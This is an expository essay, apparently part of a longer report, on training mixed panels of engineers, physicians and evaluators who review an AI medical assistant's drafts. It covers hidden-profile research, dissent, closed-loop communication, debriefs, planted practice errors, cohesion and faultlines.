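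The evidence that worksheets improve group decisions is weak. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and sorted all the information were more likely to identify the best option. Coffeng and colleagues gave some groups a sheet for rating each candidate on ten competencies, and had others assign each member a candidate to represent. Of the 21 groups that used either procedure, 3 chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 that used neither. The difference is well within chance, and the board members' procedure depended on which meeting they attended, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But members who used a procedure felt that they had weighed the pros and cons better. A worksheet can only organise the facts that people put on it, and it can look thorough even when facts are missing.

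### Real and assigned dissent

If stating a verdict early cuts a discussion short, disagreement should keep it going. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested this with 135 groups of three students, who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these qualities, three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers asked each student privately for a preference, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

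| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups in which every member had the full information chose correctly. Groups with some disagreement brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 54% in groups that agreed. They also talked for longer, about 26 minutes instead of 15. One group that agreed compared preferences and chose its candidate without mentioning any facts.

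Dissent therefore produced both more facts and better decisions. Among the groups that disagreed, those with a supporter of the best candidate were right more than twice as often as the others, even though they did not mention more facts overall. Someone has to argue for the right option, or at least keep it under discussion. The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong is less certain, since the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant.

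The medical panel normally has two options. If all three reviewers lean towards release and that is a mistake, any reviewer who disagrees is right, so they can't disagree and all be wrong. A hospital could allow more disagreement by adding options, such as releasing the draft with a warning or holding it until someone repeats the kidney test. Reviewers who all lean towards release might then disagree about the warning and have to explain why. The pilot experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it.

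A lone supporter doesn't always prevail. In 16 of Coffeng's groups of board members, one person initially favoured the best candidate, but only 2 of those groups chose that candidate. Differences in instructions and time may partly explain this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that each of them held some unique facts, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that they could take their time. The board members were also told that there was a best candidate, but not that their information differed, and they had 15 minutes. A hospital can easily tell its reviewers that each of them probably has a fact the others lack, but it shouldn't expect this to be enough, because the students who agreed with one another had heard it too.

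When nobody disagrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person privately thinks. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. They caution that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Coffeng and colleagues add that the gain was small and came from a subset of only 25 groups. The experiment in the table above, in which each member defended an assigned option, found no improvement in decisions.

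Assigned dissent is probably weaker because colleagues can tell that the advocate is playing a part, and the advocate may not have the missing fact. An engineer whose turn it is to object can ask whether the guideline is recent, but only the physician can mention the dehydration, and she may not know that it matters.

A language model could play devil's advocate instead, which might spare the reviewers some of the friction. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with groups that made decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when an artificial devil's advocate argued against it. This is the experiment on dissent closest to the panel's work, but it is a single experiment, and a hidden profile would be a harder test. A devil's advocate with access only to the assistant's input would have the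 same three-month-old kidney value and no record of last week's dehydration. It might help most by asking what has happened to the patient since that kidney test.

### Speaking up to someone senior

A fact is harder to bring up when the person who knows it has the least standing in the room. Deference to authority is a known risk in double checks of drug doses, and may also have affected the grant panel that included patients. On the medical panel, standing partly depends on the subject. The engineer and the physician are each laypeople in the other's field, so the engineer has less standing when questioning a dose. But because the review concerns patients at the physician's hospital, the panel will probably give her opinion more weight on most drafts.

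Status can make it even harder to tell people something they can't confirm. The physician's colleagues will probably take her word about the dehydration, but when the engineer says that the model used an old kidney value, the physician may assume that the engineer has misread the log.

The discussion leader can make this easier or harder. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, found that groups with a participative leader discussed more information than groups with a directive one. They discussed more of both the facts everyone had and the facts only one member had, so to draw out facts that only one member has, a leader must ask for them as well as encourage participation.

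Airlines and hospitals often teach junior staff to speak up, for example by repeating a concern if no one answers. A hospital considering such a course should ask whether it has changed any decisions, because people who voice more concerns may still lose the argument. None of the hidden-profile experiments above trained a junior member to contradict a senior one, so they are only indirect evidence about these courses. The board members who alone favoured the best candidate were experienced, and nearly all of them ended up choosing someone else. A course might have helped any who kept quiet, but if some spoke and failed to persuade, their colleagues should have had the training instead.

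The senior reviewers therefore need at least as much training as the junior ones. A trainer could teach the physician to ask two questions when the engineer raises a fact she can't verify: how does the engineer know it, and what would it mean for the patient if it were true? The second question connects the old kidney value to the dehydration.

### A procedure that a trainer could teach

No experiment has tested the following five steps together. The evidence for each varies a good deal.

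1. *Write down the facts, then the verdict.* Each reviewer works alone with the chart, the logs or the error reports open, marks any fact that the others may not have, and keeps the verdict private. This preserves real disagreement, which helped in the pilot experiment. Marking facts is a guess at what would help.

2. *Go round with facts only.* Each reviewer reads out the marked facts first, and nobody says "release" or "hold". This step has the strongest support, from the groups that solved 40% of hidden profiles instead of 7%. Letting the person with the least standing begin is sensible, but these experiments don't test it.

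3. *Put every fact on one list with its owner's role beside it.* Expert roles improved decisions, and listing helped individuals. The board members' results are a warning not to treat a full page as proof of a good discussion.

4. *Reveal the verdicts and hear the minority first.* The dissenting reviewer explains the objection before anyone answers it. In the pilot experiment, groups with one supporter of the right candidate did far better than the rest, though the researchers did not vary who spoke first.

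5. *If everyone agrees, imagine that the decision has gone wrong.* The reviewers suppose that the patient had a serious bleed after they released the draft, and list what could have caused it. Nicholson and colleagues found that a similar exercise improved both the exchange of information and the decision in a hiring task. The panel can prepare for this step with a fixed plan, such as "if we are about to release, we first read out every reason to hold". Thürmer and colleagues found that groups with an if-then plan to review the merits of the options they didn't favour did better than groups that had merely resolved to do so.

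In the running example, the second step would probably be enough. The engineer reads out that the model used a kidney value from three months ago. The physician, who had assumed the value was from this week, now sees why the dehydration matters. The evaluator mentions having heard of two similar cases. But people tend to play down facts that don't fit their first verdict, so some panels will hear all three facts and still release the draft.

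A trainer can test a panel by splitting the facts of an old case among the reviewers, then recording how many of the three reasons to hold the draft came up and whether the panel held it. The reviewers' own impression of the discussion can't replace these results, since the board members were satisfied with theirs. Some practice drafts should be sound, with unusual facts that turn out to be harmless. Otherwise the reviewers may learn to treat any fact known to only one of them as a reason to hold.

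## Practising roles, hand-offs and escalation

Reviewers can know exactly who does what and still fail to do it when a draft arrives ten minutes before the end of a shift. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pairs tied a shoelace together, each person using one hand. All of them were experts at tying their own shoes, but the pairs took about 20 attempts to get close to the speed of one person working alone. They already knew the knot and what their partner had to do, but they lacked practice in doing it together.

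### How a warning gets lost

Suppose on a Friday afternoon the AI medical assistant recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The physician and the evaluator both look up whether the drug interacts with the patient's other medicines, because neither tells the other what they are checking. Nobody opens the operating schedule, which lists the patient for surgery on Saturday morning, when a blood thinner could cause dangerous bleeding.

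The engineer sees that the model used an old kidney value, writes "kidney input may be stale" in the panel's chat and goes home. The engineer on the next shift assumes the physician has dealt with it. The physician thinks the message is about a slow screen. She has doubts about the dose, but she believes it takes two votes to stop a release. The evaluator believes only the hospital can stop one. The draft goes out after the ward calls for the third time.

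Dividing up the checks beforehand could have prevented the duplicated check and the missing one. But the engineer's warning would still have been lost, and the physician still would not have known that she could stop the release. Those two failures were in communication between people who had each done part of their job well.

Hospital emergency departments have the same problem. Valentine and Edmondson (2015), in *Team Scaffolds*, cite a review of 54 malpractice incidents in one such department, which concluded that appropriate teamwork would have prevented 8 of 12 deaths. That is a large share, even allowing for hindsight and for the fact that malpractice files aren't a fair sample of a department's work.

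Time pressure probably makes matters worse. Dijkstra, Renden and colleagues (2021), in *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, reviewed 15 studies of teams outside medicine. Teams under stress tended to focus on their immediate task, lose track of who was responsible for what and understand the situation less well. In one study of nuclear power plant crews, members under stress asked one another for more information but passed on less. Dijkstra and colleagues rated the evidence as good in only 4 of the 15 studies.

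### What flight crews and hospital teams practise

Airlines developed crew resource management after accidents in which somebody in the cockpit had the necessary information but the crew didn't act on it. In 1978, for example, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing gear problem, although other crew members had mentioned the fuel. The training covers communication, shared understanding and awareness of the situation, usually practised in a simulator. *Spaceflight human optimization and performance* recommends similar training for astronauts, in skills that include briefing, cross-checking, challenging authority appropriately and recovering from failed communication.

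TeamSTEPPS, a US government course for hospital staff, adapts these ideas. It teaches leadership, situation monitoring, mutual support and communication, and gives staff fixed phrases and formats. For instance, a nurse who calls a doctor describes the situation, the background, her assessment and her recommendation, in that order. In that format, the engineer's message would have been: "The draft recommends a full dose. The model used a kidney value from March. The dose may be too high. Please hold the draft until there is a new value." This takes longer to type than "may be stale", but the physician doesn't have to guess what it means.

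Both kinds of training teach closed-loop communication, which comes from military radio. Espevik, Johnsen and colleagues (2021), in *Teamwork on Patrol*, describe its three steps. The sender addresses a message to a particular person, by name if possible. The receiver confirms it aloud and asks about anything unclear. The sender then checks that the receiver has understood it, which closes the loop.

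The receiver of a message should say what she is going to do about it. On the panel, the physician would answer, "The kidney value is from March, so I'm holding the draft until the laboratory sends a new one," and the engineer would confirm. If the physician had thought the message was about a slow screen, her answer would have revealed the misunderstanding. Saying "OK" or repeating the engineer's words would not have revealed it, since people can repeat a sentence they don't understand.

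Confirming receipt could help when messages go missing. Suppose a warning has to pass through three hand-offs, each with a 90% chance of success. It reaches the last person 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If senders notice a missing confirmation in eight out of ten cases and try once more, each hand-off succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 97.2% of the time, and the warning reaches the last person 92% of the time. This only works if the sender remains responsible until the confirmation arrives. An engineer whose shift is ending should stay on the line or pass the unconfirmed warning to the next engineer by name.

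Espevik and colleagues cite a study of children's trauma care in which closed-loop communication was associated with fewer errors and faster work. They also cite concerns that constant confirmations can overload a team and delay treatment. In the nuclear plant study that Dijkstra and colleagues reviewed, the crews that handled a simulated crisis best had shorter exchanges between fewer people. A panel could reserve closed-loop communication for hand-offs between shifts and messages that might change a verdict, and skip it for routine matters such as whether everyone has the guideline open.

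Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority when colleagues don't act on it. TeamSTEPPS teaches staff to voice a safety concern at least twice, and then to go to a supervisor if the answer is still unsatisfactory. Before the panel can do this, the three institutions have to agree on who may stop a release and whom to call next. One workable rule is that any reviewer, acting alone, may pause a draft for 15 minutes but must call a named senior doctor at once. The reviewers should practise making the call, because someone who has never phoned the senior doctor on a Friday evening may hesitate to call about a doubtful dose.

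### Police patrols and an eight-hour course

The theory behind TeamSTEPPS includes five teamwork behaviours: leading, putting the team's goals first, monitoring colleagues' work, helping without being asked, and adapting. According to the theory, these depend on a shared mental model, closed-loop communication and mutual trust. Espevik and colleagues tested the theory, and a course based on it, with 83 pairs of Norwegian police officers.

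Each pair had to guard the back door of a hostel after a knifepoint robbery. A man came out who resembled the suspect but wore light grey trousers instead of black and carried a short umbrella. Thirty seconds later, the real suspect came out with one hand in his pocket and drew the knife. Two police instructors, each with more than 20 years of service, watched and agreed on scores for the pair's teamwork, awareness of the situation and decisions.

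Pairs that scored higher on closed-loop communication also scored higher on awareness (a correlation of 0.88) and on decisions (0.86). The figures for shared mental models were 0.83 and 0.81. These are only correlations, and they are suspiciously high. Even mutual trust, which is hard to observe, had a correlation of 0.80 with decisions. The same two instructors scored both the teamwork and the performance, so a successful arrest may have led them to raise all the scores, which is the halo effect again.

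Espevik and colleagues conclude that the shared mental model matters most, because it helped explain performance even after they had accounted for closed-loop communication. It explained another 4.7% of the differences in awareness between pairs. But their published correlations imply that closed-loop communication would explain about another 13% if they accounted for the shared mental model first. If anything, communication appears to be the stronger predictor, though neither analysis can show that either factor causes good performance.

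The same study includes a controlled evaluation of the course, with officers assigned at random. Of the pairs tested, 27 had taken the eight-hour course two to six months earlier. Three of those hours were about teamwork. In one exercise, the other team members worked blindfolded on an unfamiliar problem. The leader could not see what they were doing and could talk to them only by intercom. The trainers secretly gave one blindfolded member vital information, and the team could solve the problem if that member passed it on and the others responded.

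The instructors who scored the test didn't know which pairs had taken the course. The trained pairs did no better than the others on any of the ten measures. By a rough calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a point on the seven-point scales, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Some trained officers also missed the test because of other duties, which may have made the groups less comparable.

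In an earlier evaluation, officers had rated the course as relevant and felt they had learned from it. A hospital that relies on an end-of-course questionnaire could therefore be badly misled. Espevik and colleagues suggest that eight hours were too few, that the officers had forgotten some of the material, or that working with an unfamiliar partner cancelled the benefit. The trial doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but all three would be reasons for reviewers to practise briefly and often with the people they work with. *Using theories of behaviour change to transition multidisciplinary trauma team training* similarly proposes spreading training over time, with quick repetitions, for trauma teams that form on the spot.

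### Breaking the routine on purpose

A panel that always practises the same sequence may not know how to respond when something interrupts it. In perturbation training, trainers disrupt a team's usual coordination while it is still learning the task, for example by cutting a communication link. The members then have to find another way to get information to the person who needs it.

Gorman and colleagues explain the idea with dynamical systems theory, which describes how the behaviour of connected parts changes over time. A team tends to settle into a pattern of interaction. Once that pattern is stable, a disturbance has little lasting effect on it, but a team that hasn't settled yet responds much more strongly. On this account, trainers should start the disruptions early, before the panel gets used to one way of working.

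In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared perturbation training with cross-training and more traditional procedural training. They assigned 26 teams to the three methods and had each team fly nine simulated missions with an uncrewed aircraft. Three of the missions tested how well the teams adapted to new situations. Teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others in two of these. Cross-trained teams had the highest average score in the third and learned more about teamwork, while teams with procedural training adapted least.

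The teams whose shared knowledge grew did not adapt best overall. Knowing a colleague's job seems to help little if the usual way of reaching that colleague fails and the team has never had to find another. But there were only eight or nine teams per method, and the advantage applies to unfamiliar situations. Most of a panel's drafts will be routine, so this result isn't a reason for a hospital to stop teaching procedures.

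On the medical panel, the trainer could let the reviewers complete a few practice drafts normally and then switch off the chat, replace the physician with an on-call colleague, or make the log viewer unavailable. If the log viewer is down, the engineer can't confirm which kidney value the model received. A panel that adapts well will ask the ward for the latest value and check the dose against it directly, rather than wait for the log viewer or release the draft without that check. The trainer should vary the disruptions, because a team that faces the same one each time will just learn a second routine.

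People who take part in such exercises seem to value surprise. *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* reports interviews with staff after a crisis exercise at a university hospital. The staff said that unannounced scenarios and realistic stress helped. They thought that an artificial setting and long sessions, in which concentration declined, made exercises less useful. These are opinions, since nobody measured the staff's performance.

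### Panels that form for one case

Some panels can't practise together because the three people on duty have never met and won't work together again. Valentine and Edmondson studied this problem in an American emergency department where staff changed constantly. Under the old system, patients' charts lay on a counter, and any available nurse, junior doctor or senior doctor could pick one up. A doctor with six patients might share them with six different nurses, and staff often didn't know whom to tell about a test result.

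The hospital then divided the department into four areas called pods. Each pod had a senior doctor, one or two junior doctors and usually three nurses, who shared responsibility for a queue of patients. Staff joined a pod more or less at random at the start of a shift, and the whole team might change within five hours. The researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after working together for an hour.

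Valentine and Edmondson call such a structure a team scaffold. It has a clear boundary, so everyone can see who is on the team now, and a fixed set of roles that any qualified person can fill. The people in those roles are jointly responsible for a whole task. In interviews, staff described telling each other about progress, agreeing on priorities and reminding colleagues of unfinished work. These exchanges were sometimes unfriendly. One senior doctor asked repeatedly for a patient's tests and was still waiting two hours later, by which time both doctor and patient were angry.

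After the change, patients moved through the department 40% faster. This figure compares one hospital before and after a reorganisation, and the hospital had performed so poorly that a national comparison treated it as an outlier, so it had unusual room to improve. The redesign also standardised nursing assessments and laboratory work, added computer alerts for overdue orders, and gave all staff at least one practice shift. The 40% is the combined result of all these changes, and it measures speed, not whether doctors made better decisions.

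For a panel formed to review a single draft, the hospital could prepare a page listing the engineer, physician and evaluator on duty, the checks each must complete, who can pause the release, and whom to call. A shared screen could show which checks are unfinished. The three would share responsibility for the draft until they release it or the senior doctor takes over.

Pod members shared responsibility in a small group that could see what each of them was doing, which made it harder to loaf as people did in the monitoring experiments. One doctor said, "You cannot hide from the pod." Reviewers on a video call can hide quite easily, so the screen should show each person's finished checks under their name. Even with a good scaffold, reviewers know less about one another than colleagues who have trained together.

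### The debrief, step by step

In a debrief, which the armed forces call an after-action review, a team discusses what happened, why, and what to change. If the panel has just practised with the Friday draft and released it, a useful debrief might take 20 minutes.

Working alone, each reviewer first writes down what they knew, when they learned it, whom they told and what they expected to happen next. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes this order in military practice, where members review a mission on their own before they meet. On the panel, it lets the physician record that she thought "stale" referred to the screen before hearing the engineer explain what the word meant.

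The reviewers then reconstruct the sequence of events together from the chat, the logs and their notes. The trainer asks what a reviewer knew at each point, because everyone now knows the dose was wrong and will find the warning more obvious than it was.

Next, they look for the causes. Gu and colleagues report that military reviewers usually sort errors into perception, decision and execution. The engineer perceived the old kidney value and rightly decided to warn the others, but executed the warning badly. The physician misperceived the message. She also didn't know she was allowed to pause the release. That is the fault of whoever wrote the rules, and more practice reading charts would not correct it.

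Finally, the reviewers choose one or two changes and decide who will make them and by when. For example, the engineer will name the recipient of every warning, and the hospital will put the rule for pausing a release on the review screen. Then they try another draft to find out whether the changes work.

The trainer can use guided team self-correction rather than simply lecturing the panel about its mistakes. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues studied this method with navy teams in 2008. A facilitator asks members for examples of their own good and bad teamwork, and organises the discussion around a list of teamwork skills drawn up by experts. Teams that used it developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork than teams whose debriefs went through events in order with less participation. The debriefs differed in both structure and participation, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The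 panel can combine the two kinds of debrief by briefly reconstructing events and then asking how well its members passed on information, supported one another and raised concerns.

Meta-analyses by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) and Keiser and Arthur (2021) both found that debriefs improve performance on average. The evidence comes from areas such as military and medical training, where many trainees can find out how their decisions turned out. A crew in a simulator, for example, usually learns whether the aircraft landed. Reviewers of AI outputs may never get this feedback, such as whether the dose in an AI's answer was right.

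### Coaching by AI

Human trainers can't sit beside every panel, so some researchers have tried to build AI systems that coach teams while they work. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a randomised trial with 60 people recruited online. Each person worked with a computer-controlled teammate on two simulated tasks: carrying three heavy boxes to a truck together, and rescuing up to seven people from a flood. Both teammates could see only part of the scene, and they couldn't talk to each other.

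The coach, which could see everything, had learned from earlier players' moves to infer where each teammate was heading. When their plans seemed to conflict, it paused the task and recommended what to do. The 30 people with the coach averaged 90.8 on the box task, compared with 78.6 for the 30 without it. On the flood task, those with the coach averaged 6.1 and those without it 5.3, a difference of nearly one person rescued. The coach intervened about four times per attempt in the box task and twice in the flood task.

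These are clear gains, but they may have come as much from the coach having information that the players couldn't see as from better teamwork. Seo and colleagues also measured performance while the coach was present, so the trial doesn't show whether people learned to coordinate without it. Nobody in the trial worked with another person. The coach could also calculate the best move because the game had fixed rules, whereas no such calculation exists for a patient whose combination of illnesses the guideline doesn't cover.

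A coach for the medical panel would not need to determine the right dose, however. It could point out that two reviewers have opened the same page and nobody has opened the operating schedule, or that the engineer's warning has gone unanswered for five minutes. When the coach in the trial did not intervene, it displayed "Keep up the good work." Reviewers might take that to mean they had checked everything, and so make an omission error. A safer default message would list the checks that are still open.

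AI could also help with the debrief. Gu and colleagues built a tool for people who have worked with an AI agent in the game Minecraft. It replays the human's and the agent's views side by side, marks the agent's decisions on a timeline and lets the person ask a language model why the agent did something. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough, the player can ask which stage of its plan it was in.

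Gu and colleagues have published the tool and a plan for a user study, but no results, so we don't yet know whether it improves teamwork. The language model answers questions using the logs and a written description of the agent, not the video. In earlier research they cite, language models' explanations of a robot's behaviour were clear but not always accurate. A panel that used such a tool to find out why the medical assistant had chosen an old kidney value would need to check the answer against the logs, because that answer is also an AI output and could be wrong.

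### Planted errors

Reviewers can learn from experience only if they find out how their decisions turned out. A panel that holds a draft never sees what the recommended dose would have done, and when it releases one, the patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether releasing it was right.

Suppose 5% of released drafts recommend too high a dose of a blood thinner, and 6% of patients given that dose have a serious bleed, compared with 2% of patients on the correct dose. When the panel releases a draft with too high a dose, the patient has no serious bleed 94% of the time, and the reviewers may conclude that their judgement was sound. Among 10,000 released drafts, 30 bleeds would follow an excessive dose and 190 would follow a correct one. After about six in seven bleeds, the reviewers would therefore learn to distrust a decision that was right.

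Trainers can provide better feedback by planting known errors in practice drafts. They take a sound draft, change one thing, and record what they changed and where a reviewer could have noticed it. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then shows the screeners whether they spotted them.

The trainer knows where each error is, so they can also identify the step at which the panel missed it or failed to pass it on. In this hypothetical example, a panel has reviewed 20 drafts, each with one planted error.

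| What happened to the error | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Someone opened the record that revealed it | 18 |
| That person noticed it | 16 |
| They told the colleague who could judge it | 11 |
| The colleague understood the warning | 10 |
| The panel held the draft because of it | 9 |

The panel caught fewer than half the errors, although at least one reviewer noticed 16 of them. The largest loss was the five errors that a reviewer noticed but didn't pass on, so the panel needs practice in reporting concerns. Another course on spotting errors would do little to help. With only 20 drafts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so the trainer should collect results over several months before comparing panels or announcing an improvement.

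As in the exercises with split facts, some practice drafts must be free of errors, or the trainer cannot count false alarms. Reviewers who find errors in half of the practice drafts may also become too suspicious of ordinary drafts, or less careful when they return to a queue where errors are rare.

For this reason, a hospital may want to put a few planted drafts about invented patients into the panel's normal queue. The software must stop these drafts from reaching a ward even if the panel releases them. Reviewers should know that drafts are planted, but not when, and should get the result soon after each decision. Individual results are worth including because they discourage loafing. But if managers use the results to punish people, reviewers will probably put their effort into spotting the planted drafts.

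Good planted errors are hard to write because trainers tend to plant the ones they can imagine, such as a misplaced decimal point. The panel may catch all of these and still miss the mistakes the model actually makes. The developer, the hospital and the government body should each contribute errors from real incidents, including omissions and errors that become visible only when two reviewers combine what they know. Gu and colleagues plan a user study that would similarly introduce random faults into what an AI agent perceives, decides or does, and test whether its human partner can tell why it behaves oddly.

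A trainer can use a case with no known right answer to test whether the reviewers found the latest kidney test result, passed it on and knew who could pause the draft. The trainer can't plant a known error in such a case.

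## Cohesion and loyalty among reviewers from different institutions

Months of practice drafts and debriefs also change how reviewers feel about one another, while each stays loyal to the institution that pays them. Psychologists have studied cohesion and divided loyalties in sports teams, military units, companies and student groups, but hardly at all among people who review AI outputs.

### Commitment to the task and liking for colleagues

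Cohesion questionnaires usually measure commitment to the task separately from liking for other members, and some also measure pride in belonging to the group.

*The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, an early meta-analysis, found a small but highly significant link between cohesion and performance. It attributed most of the link to commitment to the task, and concluded that success probably strengthens cohesion more than cohesion improves performance. Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and performance in groups*, used newer methods and gave more weight to liking. They found that liking, commitment and pride were each related to performance independently of the other two.

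Beal and colleagues also found that cohesion was more closely related to members' behavior than to their results, and more closely related to efficiency, which takes time and effort into account, than to effectiveness. A cohesive panel might therefore get through its queue more smoothly but not catch many more dangerous doses.

In the early analysis, cohesion was no more strongly linked to performance in groups whose members depended heavily on one another, but Beal and colleagues found that the link grew stronger as the work required closer interaction. If the later analysis is right, cohesion should matter a good deal to a panel that has to combine a log entry with a fact from the chart.

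It is less clear that a hospital can improve a panel by making it more cohesive. The early analysis found a weaker link between cohesion and performance when experimenters created the cohesion than when they measured what members already felt. Some of the measured link could therefore come from success making people fond of their group. But experimenters often try to create cohesion by simple means, such as telling strangers that they are well matched, which may produce little of it.

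Attachment to a panel can help its members work together because people do things for a group they care about that nobody could order them to do. An engineer might call from home about a kidney value, or a physician might patiently explain the same chart twice. Reviewers who trust one another may also find it easier to admit that they don't understand something.

The same attachment can keep people quiet. Suppose a physician thinks there is a one in ten chance that a dose is too high. That is reason enough to speak up if she is mainly committed to the patient's safety. But if she mainly wants to keep on good terms with the engineer, who has already stayed an hour late, she may say nothing because nine times out of ten she would be delaying everyone needlessly.

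### The dispute over groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of this danger in 1972. He used the word groupthink for a desire to agree so strong that members stop weighing alternatives realistically. Cohesion was the central condition in his theory, and he thought it became dangerous when combined with others, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, and stress. His main example was the American government's decision to support the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Janis considered President Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis the following year a success, and noted that it involved many of the same advisers but a more open procedure.

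Some historical research supports Janis. Philip Tetlock found in 1979 that leaders' public statements were more simplistic in the crises Janis had classed as groupthink than in those he had not. Herek, Janis and Huth later examined a larger set of international crises and found that they tended to end worse when the decision procedure had more faults. Both studies suggest that closed-minded decisions are bad, but neither shows that cohesion causes closed-mindedness. Researchers may also see more faults in a decision procedure when they know the crisis ended badly.

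Experiments have given the theory less support. In 1977, Matie Flowers varied cohesion and leadership and found that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, while cohesion made no clear difference. Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that supporters of the theory had relied too much on selected disasters, and that hardly anyone had tested it as a whole. A 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues may explain some of the conflicting results. It suggested that groups tend to make worse decisions when their cohesion is based on liking, and better ones when it is based on commitment to the task.

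The hidden-profile experiments are a further reason for doubt. Groups that agreed from the start rarely chose the right pilot, and a shared first impression and a short discussion seem enough to explain this without strong bonds between members.

The hypothesis that cohesion by itself ruins decisions is poorly supported. Friendship may make people reluctant to object when they don't care much about the task, but there is less evidence for this than the fame of the word "groupthink" suggests. A hospital needn't keep its reviewers from becoming friends, and has more reason to worry about a senior physician who announces her verdict first.

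### What team building adds

Team building is the usual way to make a group more cohesive, and the term covers activities with little in common. In goal setting, the panel might agree to return every urgent draft within 20 minutes and to catch more planted errors than last month. In role clarification, the members decide who does each task, such as checking the kidney value. Work on interpersonal relations is meant to build trust and encourage open conversation, perhaps through a day away from the hospital. In problem solving, the members identify a difficulty in their own work, such as warnings that nobody answers, and plan how to deal with it.

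*Does Team Building Work?* (Klein, DiazGranados and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of four kinds of team building. All four had a positive effect, but goal setting and role clarification had larger effects than interpersonal relations and problem solving. Team building as a whole had the most effect on attitudes, such as trust, and processes, such as coordination. Large teams appeared to benefit most, so a panel of three would probably benefit less.

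A 1999 meta-analysis, which Klein and colleagues set out to update, looked only at performance and found no reliable benefit from team building overall, and none at all on objective measures. Only role clarification seemed to improve performance. The two analyses can both be right if team building mostly changes how people feel and work together, and those changes only sometimes affect performance. People who have just spent a pleasant day away are also likely to rate their team more highly, whether or not it has improved.

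Both analyses favour role clarification, but only the later one favours goal setting. A hospital with one afternoon available should therefore use it to clarify the reviewers' roles and the panel's goals, and let the reviewers get to know each other while working on a practice draft. A dinner does no harm, but the evidence for it is weaker.

When three employers are involved, the panel may agree on a goal that a member's employer doesn't share. Speed is an easy goal to agree on and measure, and a developer waiting to launch will like it.

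### When several differences coincide

Lau and Murnighan introduced the term faultline in 1998 for a dividing line that can split a group when several of its members' differences coincide. Two equally diverse panels can have very different faultlines. For example, two panels might each have three engineers and three physicians, with three of the six members from the developer and three from the hospital. On the first panel, every engineer works for the developer and every physician for the hospital. On the second, one engineer works for the hospital and one physician for the developer, so its faultline is weaker.

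A common measure of faultline strength is the largest share of the differences between members that any split into two subgroups can explain. On the panel where profession and employer coincide, the split between engineers and physicians explains 100% of the differences. On the mixed panel, the same split explains all the differences in profession but only a ninth of those in employer. The average is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 56%, and no other split explains more.

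A disagreement about a dose can easily become one between two professions and two employers on the first panel. On the mixed panel, the hospital's engineer has something in common with people on both sides and can explain to the physicians why a log entry matters without seeming to defend the developer.

Thatcher and Patel (2011) combined the research in a meta-analysis, *Demographic Faultlines*. Groups with stronger faultlines had more conflict, both about the task and between people, were less cohesive and performed worse. Their members were also less satisfied, though the difference was larger for performance. These relationships were stronger in laboratories than in workplaces. Differences in sex and race contributed more to the strength of faultlines than differences in professional background, education, age or length of service.

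Most of this evidence is about demographic differences, and little of it is directly about employers. Differences in employer could divide a panel more deeply than differences in age, since employers have interests that age groups don't. But people who work for different employers also expect to disagree on some points, which may make disagreement less personal. The hospital is also paying the panel partly to bring out disagreements about the task.

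Two members of the three-person medical panel can side against the third, even though the panel is too small to divide into two camps. This is more likely if the evaluator trained as a software engineer and used to work for the developer. The evaluator and the engineer would then share a vocabulary, former colleagues and perhaps an idea of what counts as a normal error rate, none of which the physician shares. A communication course might help the physician follow the conversation, but appointing an evaluator with clinical experience would help more.

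### Strong teams inside a larger system

Each reviewer comes from a team. The engineer works with other engineers at the developer, the physician with the staff of a ward, and the evaluator with an office that follows reports from many hospitals. These teams form a multiteam system, a group of teams that depend on one another and pursue their own goals but share at least one. Here, the shared goal is for the assistant's answers to help patients and not harm them.

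A multiteam system can fail even when every team in it is competent. *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (de Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999. One team's software gave thruster force in imperial units, but another team's software expected metric units, so the spacecraft came too close to Mars.

Luciano et al. (2018) describe the problem as a paradox, because an organisation has to build strong teams that must also work well as parts of something larger. In *Multiteam Systems in the U.S. Army*, a review for the US Army, Keiser (2021) writes that the cohesion that helps a team by itself can feed competition and conflict with other teams. For example, the developer's engineers may trust one another completely and often joke about hospital staff who can't fill in a form. When a ward complains about a dose,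 they conclude among themselves that a nurse entered the value wrongly, and nobody rings the ward to check because the explanation seems obvious to all of them.

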